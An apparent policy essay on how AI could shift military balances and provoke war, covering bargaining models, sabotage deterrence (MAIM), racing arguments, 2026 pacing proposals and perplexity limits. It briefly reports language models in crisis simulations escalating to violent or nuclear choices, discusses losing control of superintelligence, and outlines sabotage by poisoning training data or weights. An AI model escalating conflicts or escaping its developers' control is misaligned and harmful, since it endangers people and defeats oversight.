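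One of the states has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is about to field better AI, which would cut that chance to 10%. Winning is worth 10 to the state, and fighting takes away 1 whether it wins or loses. War today is therefore worth 4 on average (half of 10, minus 1), while war after the rival fields its better AI is worth 0 (a tenth of 10, minus 1). At that point the state's threat to fight is empty, so the rival has no reason to share anything with it.

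| | Falls from 50% to 10% in one year | Falls 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Value of fighting next year | 1 − 1 = 0 | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 |
| Most that peace can offer now | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0 | 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 |

If the whole fall comes in one year, the rival can offer all of this year's income but can't credibly promise anything after that. Peace is worth at most 1.0, so the state fights. If the fall comes in steps of 5 points a year, the state can still threaten a war worth 3.5 next year, and the rival has to give it at least that much to avoid one. Peace is then worth up to 4.15, so the state does not fight. Peace remains the better choice in every later year, although the state ends up just as weak after eight years.

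Both sides would gain from a deal, because war would cost them a combined 2. The rival might sincerely promise to share the income after becoming stronger, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

In this example, the state fights if it expects to lose more than about 7 points in a year. This assumes that the rival will later keep everything the weaker state cannot win by force. If the weaker state could bargain for everything its rival could not win by force, peace after a sudden fall would be worth 2.8, which is still less than 4, but the state would fight only if it expected to lose more than about 27 points in a year. A large, sudden fall leads to war under both assumptions, but whether a moderate one does depends on who bargains better.

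Steady AI progress could also produce the sudden fall in the table if it crossed a threshold, because the fall depends on how fast military power shifts.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that explanations of this kind leave out how fighting removes the cause of the war. This gap is wide for AI. The model assumes that the winner takes everything for good, but an attack on a rival's data centers would destroy chips and leave the engineers' knowledge intact. The rival could rebuild, and the attacker would face the same choice again a few years later. The two states could also bargain over the AI program itself. If the rival agreed to spread its gains over eight years, and the other state could verify that it was doing so, the rival would avoid a war and lose only time.

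### Hidden abilities, uncertain thresholds and nuclear weapons

Both states in the model know the balance of power and how it will change. In reality, AI developers hide much of what they know about their systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had invited this scrutiny, and an armed force would probably reveal far less. Secrecy also makes it hard for a state to reassure its rivals that it has not crossed a dangerous threshold, since it can hardly prove this without showing what its systems can do.

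A state may therefore have to guess whether its rival's next model will cross a threshold. Suppose it sees a probability q that its chance of winning will drop from 50% to 10% next year, and expects no change otherwise. Then:

most that peace can offer = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 4

When q is 10%, peace is worth at most 4.24 to the state, so it waits. When q is 25%, peace is worth at most 3.7, so the state fights. The tipping point is one in six, so the state can choose war even though it thinks the sudden fall will probably not happen. Doubling the cost of war raises the tipping point to about 26%. These numbers are not forecasts, because real governments have many other reasons not to start wars, but they show how a threshold that may not exist can still affect a state's decision to go to war.

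Nuclear weapons change the result by making war far more costly. If war costs the state 20, fighting today is worth −15, which is worse than losing all future income. In this example, any war that costs more than 4 is worse than giving in. Ordinary shifts in power should therefore rarely lead nuclear powers to attack each other.

Fighting can become the better choice if the state fears for its nuclear deterrent. Suppose it considers being at its rival's mercy a disaster worth −20. Waiting is then worth 1 − 18 = −17, which is worse than the −15 from fighting. There are good technical reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a disarming strike possible, but the weaker state's leaders would have to find them convincing.

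### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to sabotage the project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state can't safely let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. They therefore expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

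The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or model weights. If that failed, it could openly hack power plants and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors think these attacks would be hard to stop. No one can currently defend a data center above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual.

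They also list what states would have to do to keep the standoff stable. Each side should know in advance which projects the others would attack and how. Developers should build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people. Inspections should separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972.

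Sabotage can sometimes take the place of war. Suppose it lowers the weaker state's payoff by 0.3 and reliably delays the rival's breakthrough by a year. Peace with sabotage is then worth up to 1 − 0.3 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.3, which is better than war. If the sabotage works only 80% of the time, the value falls to 3.58, and the state would rather fight. Schram and Yoder reach a similar conclusion in *Putting Yourself Out There*, where their formal model of shifting power shows that limited conflict can prevent major conflict and even help rivals build trust. Neither calculation includes a rival that treats sabotage as an act of war and retaliates.

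A bigger difficulty is deciding when to attack. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but no instrument can detect when a training run becomes dangerous. If progress is gradual, each model is only a little better than the last, and none obviously justifies bombing a nuclear power. A state that attacks early may destroy a harmless project, but if it waits, the rival may finish the model and copy it to other sites before the attack.

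Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often have unpredictable results, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a software bug will just fix it and start again. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a government could blame a real bug on a rival and retaliate.

The proposal also concerns superintelligence, but a military threshold may lie much lower. The first model that can guide drones through jamming, or take over a defended network, could change a war while still far below the level at which these attacks would begin. States would be unlikely to bomb each other's data centers over every such model.

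### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence first, through a program like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the plan's own assumptions count against it. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it succeeded.

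Secrecy would not solve the problem. If foreign spies can steal the research, rivals will keep pace and the project will gain little. If they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman describe three cases in which rivals might not attack. The rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could hide its progress, which they consider unlikely for such a large project. Or the rivals could believe they were about to win themselves, in which case the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

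They see two further dangers. The developer could lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than the world's armies. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level. A leader might still pull away slowly, but Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because the states falling behind would see it coming and intervene, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders.

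A threshold effect weakens part of this argument. The losing states might not see the gap coming, because military capability would leap without a leap in AI. Katzke and Futerman also expect developers to lose control more easily in a race, partly because a decisive advantage suggests extremely fast AI progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. If the military leap came from a threshold, AI progress could be slower, giving developers more time. The dangers of war and of concentrated power would remain.

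### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is possible because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so holding back is better if q is above 1/9.

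Trust is easy in the example because a state loses very little if its trust is misplaced. Suppose racing alone had a payoff of 9, and holding back alone had a payoff of -20 because the rival then became dominant. A state would have to be more than 95% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. A sharp generation gap makes restraint harder in this way, because a state that holds back alone loses more.

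Hendrycks and his coauthors are more skeptical that states would keep a promise to stop. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would continue in secret if nobody could verify the agreement. Katzke and Futerman in effect reply that verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful today because private companies train the leading models in commercial data centers and sell the same models to businesses and armed forces.

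### The case for racing

Those who favor racing point to the danger of coming second. Aschenbrenner wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", according to Katzke and Futerman. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

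Racing can be rational even for a government that knows the risks. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead and halves its own estimate of the danger. China could make the same calculation, and if both went ahead, everyone would face more risk than either government had intended to accept.

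The case also depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it quite possible that the winner's lead would be too small or too brief to use, in which case the race would bring its dangers without a usable advantage. Supporters can answer that a lead has defensive value even if it never brings dominance, since it prevents a rival from taking the lead. But the rival may be unable to tell a defensive lead from an offensive one. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that satellites would easily spot a huge government project in the desert, and that China would not simply wait for it to succeed.

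In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants democracies to slow down, coordinate with China on safety and keep their controls on chip exports. Export controls could help democracies preserve a lead while slowing down, but China has little reason to consider them friendly, and they may make it harder to win Chinese cooperation on the rest of his proposal.

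### Less time to decide

A government that believes a gap is about to open has less time to check whether that belief is correct. Suppose an intelligence agency needs six weeks to investigate a report that a rival is close to a threshold. Leaders can wait for the findings if they think the threshold is a year away, but if they think it is a month away, they have to decide before the investigation is finished.

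Mistakes are likely in such conditions. Suppose that one in twenty rival programs is close to a threshold, and that the agency's warning system detects 90% of those but raises a false alarm for about 10% of the others. An alarm then has only a 32% chance of being correct. That is still almost twice the one-in-six chance at which the state in the earlier example preferred war, so an alarm could be enough to start a war even though most alarms are false.

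*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats shorter decision times as a danger common to several paths to disaster. It argues that the world survived Cold War crises partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other. It also warns that governments could deploy AI early, in ways they can't easily reverse, because they believe a decisive advantage is coming. The paper acknowledges that its evidence for this second danger is thin.

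Leaders short of time may also rely more on AI advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are now several generations old, but a later study of twelve newer ones had similar results. Because simulations have no real consequences, they can't show how often a model would give such advice in a real crisis, but these results are a reason not to let a model decide how fast leaders act.

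Direct communication could give leaders some of that time back. Amodei welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help a government find out, before retaliating, whether sabotage caused a failed training run, though it would not prove that a rival's program is harmless.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies began to propose limits on the speed of progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work has time to keep up. The leaders were mainly concerned about misuse and loss of control, but a slower pace could also make shifts in military power less abrupt.

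Amodei's November essay outlines a law that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors unsupervised, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

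On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

In the simple model, slower progress reduces the danger of war if power is shifting steadily. A state that loses 10 points a year would rather fight, because peace is worth only 3.7 to it. Halving the pace of progress cuts the loss to 5 points a year and raises the value of peace to 4.15. But if the loss comes from crossing a threshold, slower progress delays the 40-point drop without making it smaller or less sudden, unless the weaker state uses the extra time to prepare a defense.

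A slowdown on one side also changes the balance. If all American developers stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers continued, the Americans would lose between a fifth and a half of a lead of three to seven months. The United States would therefore want to know that China was slowing down too, and both countries would need something they could measure to check this.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

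OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure a week before these proposals. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Then:

log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability given to the piece that actually came next)

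A lower number means better predictions. This number is also called the pretraining loss because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the essay. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, which developers normally use, these values mean that the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

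Perplexity has advantages as a measure to use in an agreement. It is a single number, and it has tracked progress long after models outgrew many older tests. It also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power.

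Its main weakness is that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point in December on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and it learns to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports more of Kaplan's figures:

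| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan's company has an interest in which limits its competitors accept, but the figures for OpenAI's models still support his argument.

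Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the pattern would hold there, especially once a limit left developers with no other way to improve their models.

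Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. They warn that developers could cheat, since a model trained never to use the letter Z, for example, could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They also list four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges: companies' figures are hard to compare, perplexity does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

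Other measures could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The first could give early warning of faster progress, but none of them measures what a model can do in a war.

### Why a smooth index can miss a military threshold

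A large improvement in a single skill barely changes an index that averages over all kinds of text. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns a subject of military value, and a new model predicts those sentences far better, lowering log-perplexity on them from 2.0 to 1.0. The overall figure falls by only 0.001. That is less than the width of the range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which looks like no progress.

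An index can also pass a turning point without any visible change. Nothing about the value 0.76 indicated in advance that mathematical discoveries would begin there, and Pachocki could link the two only afterward. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a useful warning that something important may happen, but an air force cannot tell from it whether the new ability will be finding mobile launchers or proving theorems.

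A military threshold depends on the weapons and the enemy as well as the AI's ability, so even a perfect measure of that ability would not be enough to locate it. If the enemy installs stronger jammers, for example, the threshold for drone guidance moves even though the model stays the same. A force can also cross a threshold by connecting an old model to better sensors.

Testing AI on complete military tasks would give better warning. The British exercises with simulated networks, for example, identified the first model that could take over a whole network. But a government would be very unlikely to show a rival how well its AI finds the rival's missile launchers. From the results, the rival could learn what to change, and a bad result would also expose the government's weakness.

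Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, because a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a dangerous ability inside a model. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it obeys the rules, but both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

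For some thresholds, governments could count equipment instead of measuring AI capability. Limits on the satellites, interceptors and undersea sensors needed for a disarming strike would work however capable the AI using them became. Such limits would not work for hacking, which needs no new weapons.
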